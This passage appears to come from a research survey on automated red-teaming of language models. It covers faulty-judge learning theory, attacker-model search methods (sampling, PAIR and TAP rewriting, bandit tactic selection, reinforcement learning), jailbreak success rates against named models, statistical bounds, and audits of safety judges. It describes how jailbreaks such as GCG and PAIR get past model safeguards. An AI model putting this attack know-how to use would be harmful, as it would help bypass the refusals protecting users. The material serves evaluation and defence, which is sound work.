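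Missing answers alone can greatly increase the number of questions a learner needs. A learner can find a single forbidden combination among 40 features from labels alone with at most 41 questions if the judge answers them all. If an opponent withholds the labels of 41 well-chosen items, out of about 1.1 trillion, any learner may need at least 779 further questions. If the opponent withholds 821, it may need at least 9,879. Wrong answers can be even worse than missing ones. Angluin and colleagues constructed a family of rules for which the number of queries needed with a malicious oracle, which can give wrong answers, exceeds every polynomial in the number needed with a limited oracle, which can only withhold them.

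These results are stated in terms of the number of errors, while developers usually measure error rates. A judge that mislabels 1% of those 1.1 trillion combinations makes about 11 billion errors, so a running time polynomial in the number of errors is not a useful guarantee. Angluin and colleagues acknowledge that their model tolerates a much lower error rate than models with random errors do. Their theorems fit a judge that errs on a few odd cases better than one that applies a wrong definition of an address.

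### Questions near the boundary

Learners that construct their own queries tend to generate examples that are hard to label. Angluin and colleagues recount how Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried in 1992 to apply one of Baum's query algorithms to handwritten digits. The algorithm generated images, typically random-looking blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, for people to label. People labeled them so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

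This failure led to the limited oracle. In one version of the model, the learner's final hypothesis may classify the unanswered items either way, because nobody cares whether a blur is a 5. That is harder to accept for forbidden outputs, because a reply can be difficult for the judge but clear to the people who set the rule, as with the blue house.

A model judge may well have the same weakness, but in a form that is harder to notice. Training pushes the learner away from replies that the judge flags, so the learner could end up producing many that the judge only just passes. Lang and Baum could see that something was wrong because the answers conflicted. A judge that runs without random sampling gives the same answer to the same borderline reply every time, so developers see no sign of doubt. They would learn more by checking whether small changes that shouldn't matter alter the label.

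### Two tests with a language model as the oracle

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, as the judge. The target was a finite automaton describing a robot's task on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava, and if it got wet, it had to visit a drying tile before recharging. The model read a description of the task and then answered questions, one at a time, about whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable. In early trials, the researchers had asked a model to write out the whole automaton and got seemingly random structures.

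The researchers noticed that the model's reasoning often expressed uncertainty before it gave a definite answer, so they let it answer "unsure". One learner found two small automata that fitted all the labels so far and queried the model about a sequence that they classified differently. If the model answered "unsure", this learner discarded the answer and made a different query. The other learner, L*, needs a label in every cell of its table, so the researchers counted "unsure" as "no".

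Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results, especially for L*, but L* still did no better than the other learner and often did worse. The researchers attribute this to L* asking many questions of little consequence, since an invented answer to any of them can add a feature that the task doesn't have. The learner also stored every answer and never repeated a question, which made all of the model's errors persistent.

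The model's labels weren't enough on their own, so the system also inferred labels from the robot's actions in two demonstrations of the task. Even with all three rules in the prompt, it took 5 to 15 rounds of this inference to reach a good automaton. A dialogue in the paper suggests one reason. The model writes that it will check every rule, but cites only one before answering. For a recharging tile followed by water, it notes only that the sequence includes a recharging tile. The same shortcut would accept water followed directly by recharging, which the rules forbid. The experiment covers one small task and one model, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues present the gains as curves, without success rates.

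*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) used older models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. A typical question was a sentence with a blank, such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and the learner recorded which pronoun the model filled in. The aim was to summarise the model's answers as *Horn rules*, which say that if certain features are present, one further feature must be too. The researchers replaced equivalence queries with random batches of sentences.

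The standard algorithm for learning Horn rules may never stop when a neural network answers its questions. If two combinations of features satisfy a set of Horn rules, the combination of features they share does too, but a network may accept both combinations and reject their overlap. Any Horn rule that excludes the overlap then also excludes at least one of the two accepted combinations. The algorithm adds such a rule, a counterexample removes it, the overlap returns as the next counterexample, and the cycle can repeat forever.

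Blum and colleagues solved this by keeping the accepted examples. When no Horn rule can exclude a rejected item without contradicting those examples, the learner writes a special exception for that item. With $v$ features, $h$ rules and $k$ possible exceptions, it needs at most $(2v+1)(h+k)$ equivalence queries. For 26 features and 50 rules, that is at most 2,650 queries with no exceptions and 55,650 with 1,000. In the worst case, $k$ grows exponentially with the number of features. The rules that Blum and colleagues extracted linked occupations to genders, in line with earlier findings of bias in these models.

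Both tests used models that are now well out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. The algorithms' problems depend less on the model. L* still cannot use "unsure" as an answer, and a learner that assumes the answers follow a tidy rule can still get stuck in a loop when they don't.

The two tests also differ in what they count as an error. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had a true task, so the model's answers could be wrong. Blum and colleagues wanted to describe the model itself, so every answer was correct by definition, including the biased ones. Developers who train against a judge want the first arrangement, but if nothing outside the judge corrects it, they get the second, and the learner approximates what the judge labels forbidden.

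### What survives when the loop stops

A little set notation shows what this means for the training loop. As before, $F$ is the forbidden set. Let $S$ be the input–output pairs that the learner may still produce, with $S_0$ as its starting value, $A$ the pairs that the attacker model can reach, and $J$ the pairs that the judge flags. A failure enters the training data only if it belongs to all three of $S$, $A$ and $J$. Assume for now that training removes exactly those pairs from $S$ and changes nothing else. The loop stops when none are left:

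$$S \cap A \cap J = \varnothing, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = S_0 \setminus (A \cap J)$$

Now take any violation that the learner can still produce. It belongs to $S$, so if it also belonged to both $A$ and $J$, the loop would not have stopped. It must therefore lie outside $A$ or outside $J$:

$$F \cap S = \big((F \cap S_0) \setminus A\big) \cup \big((F \cap S_0) \setminus J\big)$$

The remaining violations are those that the attacker model can't reach or the judge doesn't flag. Training has also removed the allowed pairs in $(S_0 \cap A \cap J) \setminus F$, which the attacker model reached and the judge wrongly flagged.

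Ten possible replies from the shop's assistant illustrate this.

| Reply | Forbidden? | Attacker reaches it? | Judge flags it? | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's street and house number | yes | yes | yes | gone |
| The full order record in French | yes | yes | yes | gone |
| "The blue house opposite the post office" | yes | yes | no | remains |
| Map coordinates of the customer's door | yes | yes | no | remains |
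| A customer's street and house number in Basque | yes | no | yes | remains |
| The street name in the first letters of a poem | yes | no | no | remains |
| The shop's own address | no | yes | yes | gone |
| The address of a public parcel locker | no | yes | yes | gone |
| The shop's own address in Basque | no | no | yes | remains |
| A delivery date | no | yes | no | remains |

The loop removed four replies, two of them correctly. Four of the six that remain are forbidden, yet the attack success rate in the last round is zero. It would be zero whatever the remaining replies were, because the loop stops only when the rate reaches zero.

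Improving only one of the two models leaves some forbidden replies in place. If the attacker model could reach everything, the loop would also remove the customer's address in Basque, along with the shop's own. The blue house, the coordinates and the poem would remain, because the judge would still pass them. With a perfect judge and the original attacker model, the loop would remove the blue house and the coordinates and keep every allowed reply, but the Basque address and the poem would remain.

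Random testing has the same limitation. If the tester samples 3,689 replies from ordinary traffic and the judge flags none, developers can claim with 95% confidence that the judge would flag at most 0.1% of replies, by the same calculation as for a perfect judge. But the true leak rate can be as high as the rate of flagged replies plus the rate of leaks that the judge passes. If the judge always passes a kind of leak that makes up 0.5% of replies, the true rate may be as high as 0.6%. A larger sample would reduce only the 0.1%.

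The loop differs here from the models of faulty oracles, in which the judge may err but the tester returns counterexamples with correct labels, which the learner uses to find the judge's errors. When the loop's attacker model finds the blue house, the judge passes it and the loop discards the evidence. Angluin and colleagues' repair needs a source of correct labels that doesn't depend on the judge, such as people who read a sample of the replies it passed.

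Real training doesn't fully match the assumption behind the derivation. A gradient update also changes the learner's behaviour on similar inputs, so training on the French record may well stop the Basque one. It may also suppress harmless replies that nobody tested, or bring back a leak that an earlier round removed. Training usually makes a reply rarer without making it impossible, and developers often stop when the budget runs out, with some known failures left. The derivation therefore doesn't predict how many violations will remain. It does show that developers can conclude from a clean final round only that the attacker model found nothing the judge would flag.

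### Safe generation from examples alone

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) ask what a learner could achieve if all its examples were correct. They build on a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, in which a *language* is any set of strings and a learner sees an endless stream of examples from an unknown language. Gold showed that the learner can't in general *identify* the language, meaning settle permanently on a correct description of it. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that the learner can always learn to *generate*, meaning that from some point on, every string it produces is new and belongs to the language.

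The new model adds a harmful language. An opponent picks a desired language $K$ and a harmful language $H$ from two known lists of candidates, and reveals one string at a time with the label "desired" or "harmful". Every string in either language appears eventually. The two languages may overlap, and the learner has to generate new strings from $K \setminus H$, the desired strings that aren't harmful. If that set is finite or empty, the learner must eventually stop generating and output a special symbol that means "nothing safe to say". The learner gets no feedback on its outputs.

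Harmful examples help less than one might expect, because a string that appears as desired may later appear as harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use this to prove that identifying the safe language is impossible in general. In their construction, every integer is desired, and zero and the positive even numbers are harmful. The negative numbers may be harmless, harmful from −1 down to some limit, or all harmful. If the learner guesses that no negative numbers are harmful, the opponent reveals that −1 is. Once the learner guesses that only −1 is, the opponent reveals that −2 is too, and so on. If the learner ever stops updating its guess, the opponent leaves the limit where it is, and the learner is permanently wrong. If the learner always updates, all the negative numbers turn out to be harmful, and it has been wrong infinitely often.

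Their other main result is that safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification. The proof uses a safe generator to compare two candidate languages, labeling one as desired and the other as harmful. If the generator finds no safe output, the first language lies inside the second. A learner that can make such comparisons can order the candidates and choose the smallest one that fits the examples, which solves the problem Gold proved unsolvable. The proof assumes a single moment after which the generator is right about every pair. The definition guarantees such a moment only for each pair separately, so this step seems to need more argument when there are infinitely many candidates. The impossibility of safe generation doesn't depend on this proof alone, because a separate construction directly shows that every learner fails, even one that can query whether any candidate $K$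 lies entirely inside any candidate $H$.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also claim that safe generation can be impossible when both languages are identifiable, since no algorithm can decide in general whether $K \setminus H$ is empty. Their example distinguishes an empty difference from one containing a single string, but the definition requires the same output in both cases, so this claim looks less secure.

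Safe generation becomes possible if both languages are identifiable and the learner can also ask whether one contains the other. It is also possible without either condition if every candidate desired language $K$ has infinitely many strings outside every candidate harmful language $H$. The learner then works with the smallest desired language and the largest harmful language that fit the examples. In the shop, the candidate rules might forbid home addresses, any place connected with a customer, or any place name at all. Even the broadest rule leaves infinitely many things to say about sofas. These rules are nested, so examples of harm never rule out a broader one, and the learner stays safe but refuses too much because it ends up obeying the broadest rule it has considered. The strategy would fail if that rule left nothing to say, and Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly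 broad definition of harm can itself make the task intractable.

Results in the limit, positive or negative, are weak evidence about finite training. A successful learner eventually stops making unsafe outputs, but the definition sets no bound on how many it makes first, which could be a billion, and the learner gets no signal that it has reached that point. A learner that erred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would count as a failure, even though it would make just 20 errors in its first million outputs, at an ever-falling rate, and developers would probably be pleased with it. The impossibility proofs also rely on candidate languages and an order of examples designed to defeat the learner, whereas developers choose much of their training data. Anastasopoulos and colleagues say that they don't aim to invalidate empirical safety research, and that a simple harmful set, such as all strings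 containing the word "bomb", should be easy to avoid.

Their model is more favourable than practice in one respect, because every harmful string eventually appears in it with a correct label. When language models run the loop, only pairs in $A \cap J$ appear as harmful, and some of these are harmless. A learner could reason correctly from these examples and still be wrong about $F$.

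## Experiments on attacker models as searchers for violations

The number of violations that remain after training depends partly on how wide a range of them the attacker model can find, and developers have no theorem for predicting that range. Researchers have to run the search and count the replies that the judge flags, some of which are false alarms.

### Four ways to search

The main search methods differ in how they use the judge's verdict after each attempt.

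*Sampling* mostly makes no use of the results of earlier attempts. Developers write one instruction for the attacker model, draw a large number of inputs, give each one to the learner and keep those whose replies the judge flags. Perez and colleagues also tried a variant that reuses successful questions. Each new instruction contained five earlier questions as examples, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one that scored 0.1.

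In *iterative rewriting*, the attacker model writes an input, receives the learner's reply and the judge's score, and writes a revised input with all of this in its context. It continues until it succeeds or reaches a set limit, then moves to the next forbidden request. A branching version develops several revisions at once and drops the weak ones, but uses many more model calls. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared PAIR, a basic rewriting method, with TAP, a branching one. Against the open model Llama-3.1-70B, both succeeded on 60% of requests, but PAIR used 26 model calls per request and TAP used 762. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 66% of requests and PAIR on 53%, with TAP using about 25 times as many calls.

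*Bandit selection* is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler must choose which machine to play next. The system uses earlier verdicts to estimate how well each tactic in a library of known tactics would work. It mostly picks promising tactics but sometimes picks one that has rarely been tried. The attacker model then writes an input using the chosen tactic. Only the selector learns, and the attacker model's weights stay fixed.

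With *reinforcement learning*, the verdicts serve as rewards for the attacker model and change its weights.

### Why an attacker model repeats its best success

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker model writes input $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the score that the judge gives the learner's reply on average. Reinforcement learning on the score alone maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

The objective is a weighted average of scores, and it is highest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring input. Writing a second input that works almost as well lowers the average, so the objective discourages the attacker model from doing so.

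Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\pi_0$. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In simplified form, the objective becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

and the best distribution is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

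Suppose the attacker model in the furniture shop starts out writing four kinds of input equally often. The table shows how often it would write each kind after training.

| Kind of input | Leaks the address | No penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order record in French | 60% | 100% | 57% | 33% |
| Courier with a torn label | 50% | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| Directions from the bus stop | 50% | 0% | 21% | 27% |
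| Blunt question | 10% | 0% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Average success rate | | 60% | 56% | 48% |

With the weaker penalty, the attacker model's success rate is four percentage points lower, but it keeps three useful attacks instead of one. The penalty only preserves variety that the original model already had. If the original model never writes in French, $\pi_0$ is zero for French inputs, and so is $\pi^*$.

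Another option is to penalise similarity between the attacks directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R(x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\mathrm{sim}(x,x')\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two independent draws from the attacker model, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. An attacker model that always writes the same input receives the full penalty, since any two of its draws are identical.

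Perez and colleagues observed this collapse in 2022. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty they tried ($\alpha = 0.3$) raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% for the prompted attacker model to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had led the attacker model to generate few other questions. With $\alpha = 0.4$, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries.

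The other methods fell in between. Reusing successful questions as examples drew more offensive replies than plain sampling, with similar variety. Fine-tuning the attacker model on its successful questions drew offensive replies about as often as reusing them did, but with less variety. A developer who only wants to know whether the chatbot can fail could use the collapsed attacker model, but its thousands of questions about invisibility are little more useful as training data than a handful would be.

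### Choosing among known tactics

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a bandit algorithm to search a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million combinations, and the researchers could make at most 10,000 attempts per experiment.

Each attempt starts with 500 random pairs. The system converts each text into ten numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network with 2,201 weights then predicts the judge's score for each pair, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The system draws a random score for each pair from that normal distribution and sends the pair with the highest draw to the attacker model. It then updates the network using the judge's verdict on the learner's reply. This method, *Thompson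 sampling*, lets unfamiliar pairs be selected sometimes because their predictions have a larger variance. A pair with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a higher draw than one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 about one time in six.

Zymet and colleagues tested an exploratory setting with large variances and an aggressive one with small variances. For comparison, they also ran an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. These are the results against the open model Llama-3-70B:

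| | Random | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random selection but only 1.2 times as many different requests. The system blocks any pair of request and tactic that has already succeeded, so the bandit reused each successful request about four times with different tactics. The exploratory bandit covered the most requests, with about a third of the aggressive bandit's successes. Which setting is better depends on whether developers want to know how many kinds of request get through or how many tactics work for a request.

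Some of what the bandits learned carried over to another model. An aggressive bandit trained against the smaller Mistral-7B and then frozen succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random selection and 45% for a bandit trained against Llama-3-70B itself.

### Written policies in place of examples

Most of these experiments start from a fixed list of forbidden requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that no such list covers every risk, and that a learner trained to refuse the listed requests can memorise them. Their system starts from written policies, each describing a class of forbidden replies. They took 14 of these policies from the rules for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. These policies cover topics including privacy, defamation and false information about elections.

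In the basic version, the attacker model, the open model Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, reads a policy and writes thousands of inputs without people supplying any tactics. The learner answers each input five times, and the input counts as a success only if the judge flags all five answers. Hu and colleagues report that this large-scale sampling works better than iterative rewriting with the same amount of compute.

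They also fine-tuned the attacker model on pairs of inputs, one successful and one unsuccessful, so that it learned to prefer the successful kind. To increase variety, they started with 5,000 pairs per policy and repeatedly dropped one of the two pairs with the most similar successes until 2,000 were left. They used another set of pairs to train the attacker model to prefer successes that read like real users' messages. A higher *fidelity* score means that the inputs look more like messages people have sent to a chatbot. The learner in these tests was Llama 3.1 8B.

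| Attacker model | Policies covered, of 14 | Success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Prompted, and told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Fine-tuned on random pairs | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned on varied pairs | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned on varied and realistic pairs | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

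Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the success rate and slightly narrowed the range of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics compared with random pairs, and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The drop was probably small because the researchers enforced variety when they selected the data and didn't have to balance it against success during training.

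In the coverage column, a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of the inputs succeed. With 20,000 inputs per policy, an attacker model could find 1,800 violations of a policy, and the policy would still count as uncovered. Developers can use the measure to compare attackers, but it doesn't show which policies the learner obeys.

On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the prompted version succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and people checked the successes. Both models are now old, and Hu and colleagues didn't test newer commercial reasoning models, partly because of the expense. Zhou and colleagues report only 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HarmBench. Much of the difference may come from the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs per request, used smaller models to select the best 30, and counted a success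 if any of those worked. Zhou and colleagues used about 12 model calls per request. Zymet and colleagues, who report 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, allowed up to 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 12 attempts would succeed 31% of the time, 30 would succeed 60% of the time, and 150 would succeed 99% of the time. Published success rates can't be compared unless the attacks were allowed similar numbers of attempts.

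### A general-purpose attacker model

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker model that takes its goal in plain language. A larger model wrote the judge's rubric and expanded each goal into specific examples and ways of disguising the request, which gave 36,220 training instructions. The attacker model received a reward of −0.2 for badly formatted output, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one.

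The attacker model was trained on 15 goals, mostly insults, threats, sexual content and similar text. Its success rate on new instructions for these goals rose from 33.9% for untrained Qwen3-8B to 85%. Its success rate rose only from 20.9% to 29.4% on six held-out goals, such as malware and code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Another version, trained against a different learner, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, though it did worse than the first on the training goals. Success on some held-out goals peaked early in training and then declined.

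The attacker model clearly learned something general, but the experiment can't separate the two causes of the gap between 85% and 29.4%. The held-out goals were different, and so was the judge, which was a set of fixed programs that mostly search for text patterns. These programs missed some successes. For example, the malware detector didn't recognise code in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language.

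The trained attacker models' successful attacks were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a set produced by the untrained model. In one configuration, this increased both variety and success on the held-out goals, but in their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacks almost stopped working. The reward doesn't compare the new attacks with each other, so an attacker model could in principle earn it by repeating a single unusual attack. Every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

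### What an empty search shows

Because the attacker model answers an equivalence query only approximately, a search that finds nothing supports no more than a statistical claim.

Suppose the attacker model makes $n$ independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of drawing a reply that the judge flags. The probability of no flags at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

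$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With no failures in 100,000 attempts, it is below 0.003%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures. The earlier figure of 3,689 is higher because that method keeps part of the 5% risk for later checks. With one failure in $n$ attempts, the bound is about $4.7/n$, which is 0.005% for Perez and colleagues' test of 100,000 questions about home addresses.

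As with samples of ordinary traffic, the bound holds only for the distribution tested, here the attacker model's own. Suppose one in 1,000 of its inputs is a courier story, and a fraudster sends only courier stories. The fraudster's success rate can then be up to 1,000 times the attacker model's, so after 100,000 attempts without a violation, the bound for the fraudster is 3% rather than 0.003%. In general, if no input is more than $w$ times as common among real attacks as in the search, $n$ attempts without a violation give a bound of $3w/n$ for real attacks. If real attackers use some kind of input that the attacker model never writes, $w$ is infinite, and no number of attempts gives a bound.

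The attempts may also not be independent. If 10,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the search contains only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher than 10,000 independent attempts would give. With rewriting and bandit methods, each attempt also depends on the earlier ones, so there is no single failure rate to bound. Developers can avoid this problem by freezing the attacker model and its selector when the search ends, then using them to draw a new sample of independent attempts.

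### When the learner is more capable than the attacker model

Finding no violations also means less if the attacker model is weak. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much this matters on more than 600 pairs of attacker model and learner. They first fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse, so that all would take part as attackers. They then ran four attack methods, three using single messages and one using a longer conversation, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

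An attacker model's average success rose almost in a straight line with its own score. For each learner, Panfilov and colleagues modelled the best success rate $p$ of an attacker model as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker model's advantage in capability, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each learner. Equal steps in $\delta$ multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If each step halves the odds, a success rate of 95% falls to 90%, 83%, 70%, 54% and then 37%. The decline is slow at first and then steep. Across the learners, success dropped quickly once the learner's score passed that of the strongest attacker model, which was about 0.62.

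If developers keep the same attacker model while the learner becomes more capable, the attack success rate may fall only because the attacker is now weaker relative to the learner, yet the drop looks like better safety training. Upgrading the attacker along with the learner avoids this. Using the learner's own base model as the attacker, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher, keeps the capability gap near zero.

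It's less clear that capability itself protects the learner. More capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues had no direct measure of it. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can make up for lower capability. Ganguli and colleagues, who used human attackers, found that models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Other kinds of model, including the plain language model, showed no such trend. Capability may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective.

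Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, treating a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. A test score only roughly represents a person who has practised attacking models for years and can also use an attacker model. In their data, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics, which suggests that the kind of ability matters.

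### People and automated search

Direct comparisons from 2025 favour automated search on volume, but people remain useful. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares success rates on a series of attack challenges. Automated approaches did better on most of them, especially those that required systematic exploration, while manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. Automation's advantage may partly reflect who used it, since people who can automate an attack may also be more skilled. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and an automated search both attempted, but up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run.

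*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most lopsided result. Three experts found 12 vulnerabilities in the open model gpt-oss-20b, while the automated system found 47 with the same number of queries. This ratio deserves little weight because the main comparison covers only one learner, the system's detector relies partly on keywords and similarity to known failures, and matching the number of queries favors a program over an expert who thinks for ten minutes before each one.

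People and programs also find different failures. Perez and colleagues' classifier rated 36% of the human adversaries' questions as offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the prompted attacker model's and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. The attacker models more often found innocent questions that drew offensive answers. Panfilov and colleagues note that some strategies people discovered, such as spreading a request over several messages, don't arise naturally in automated systems but work well on many models. It probably makes sense for developers to have people look for new ideas and attacker models try each one thousands of times.

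### Violations that the objective doesn't describe

Critics of automated search argue that an attacker model finds only what its objective describes. Padmakumar and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker trained on a general safety classifier may learn to draw out only profanity, even if the classifier also recognises many other harms.

One goal in their own experiments, for example, was to make the learner leak personal data through the web address of an image, but the attacker model's instructions didn't make clear that it had to be an image. The attacker model produced related attacks, and the detector, which looked only for images, counted no successes. Anyone who didn't check the instructions could have concluded that the learner was safe from this attack. Wei and colleagues' system shows the same tendency on a larger scale. When they removed the requirement to cover all six failure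 categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories.

Written policies answer part of this objection, because a description covers many more cases than a list of examples. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker model on nine policies and tested it on the other five. Its success rate on those five rose by a factor of two to four, so it didn't need examples of each kind of violation. It still needed the text of each policy. If the furniture shop's assistant promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, and no policy mentions refunds, nothing directs the attacker model to look for such promises or the judge to flag them.

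One part of *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou and colleagues' system, searches recent research papers for new attack methods, combines ideas from several papers, writes the code and tests it. A second part breaks a broad category such as hate speech into specific scenarios and chooses attacks according to their past success. The system succeeded in 75% of cases with only attacks designed by people, 78% with only the attacks it had proposed itself, and 82% with both (the text of the paper gives 86%).

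These are new ways of drawing out harms that somebody has already named. The system keeps a new attack only if a judge finds that it succeeds at least 30% of the time on a sample of HarmBench's listed requests. It would therefore discard a method that worked only on an unlisted kind of harm.

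## Audits of judges against human labels

The success rates in the search experiments are only as accurate as the judges that produced them. Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by having people label the same outputs and comparing the two sets of labels.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks released in 2024, came with automated judges, and their developers reported that these agreed closely with people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) rechecked HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, on 596 outputs that three people had each labelled for the benchmark. The judge matched the majority label 90% of the time. Gao's figures imply that it flagged 263 of the 270 harmful outputs (97% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless ones (84% specificity).

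Other judges can do far worse on the same outputs. Gao gave the outputs to three small general-purpose models with a short instruction to act as a judge, and they flagged 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. The weakest was right 57% of the time, while a judge that called every output harmless would have been right 55%. Gao didn't tune the instruction, so better wording might have helped.

### An audit of outputs that attacks produced

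*A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that developers validate judges on the wrong outputs. Attacks can distort a learner's replies, learners differ in style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. A judge that does well on a standard test set may therefore fail during red-teaming.

The auditors drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests at random and tried them on four open models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen 3 with 32 billion. They used five attacks. The simplest was to send the plain request and sample many replies. GCG adds a string of characters, found by optimisation, that makes the model more likely to start by agreeing, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores in the optimisation. The other two were PAIR and Best-of-N. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge then scored the replies, and the auditors kept only those it rated harmful.

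People labelled 6,642 of these replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The auditors labelled 2,370 themselves and paid labellers who had passed a ten-example quiz to do the rest. When the auditors reviewed 90 assignments, the labels agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

The auditors then tested four judges against the human labels: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For the main test, they selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for every pair of attack and learner, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). HarmBench's classifier, which was right 90% of the time on the benchmark's own outputs, scored as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% on the larger Gemma model's.

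A badly chosen threshold could explain such a result, since a judge that flags nearly everything also scores about 50% on balanced data. To test this, the auditors calculated the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing would give 0.5. JailJudge's area under the curve on Llama-3.1-8B's replies ranged from 0.48 for the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 for GCG, so no threshold would have made it reliable on these replies.

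### How the choice of outputs affects the result

The audit's sample makes the judges look less accurate than they would in ordinary use. The StrongREJECT judge had already screened out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge can label correctly. Every harmless reply left in the sample was therefore one that this judge had wrongly marked as harmful. The measured accuracy applies only to replies that pass such a screen.

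In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labelled replies without screening them first, so their results show how large this effect is. They ran GCG on two older Llama models and compared eight evaluators on all 1,040 replies. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four versions of a GPT-4o judge. One of the researchers labelled every reply and found 48 successful attacks.

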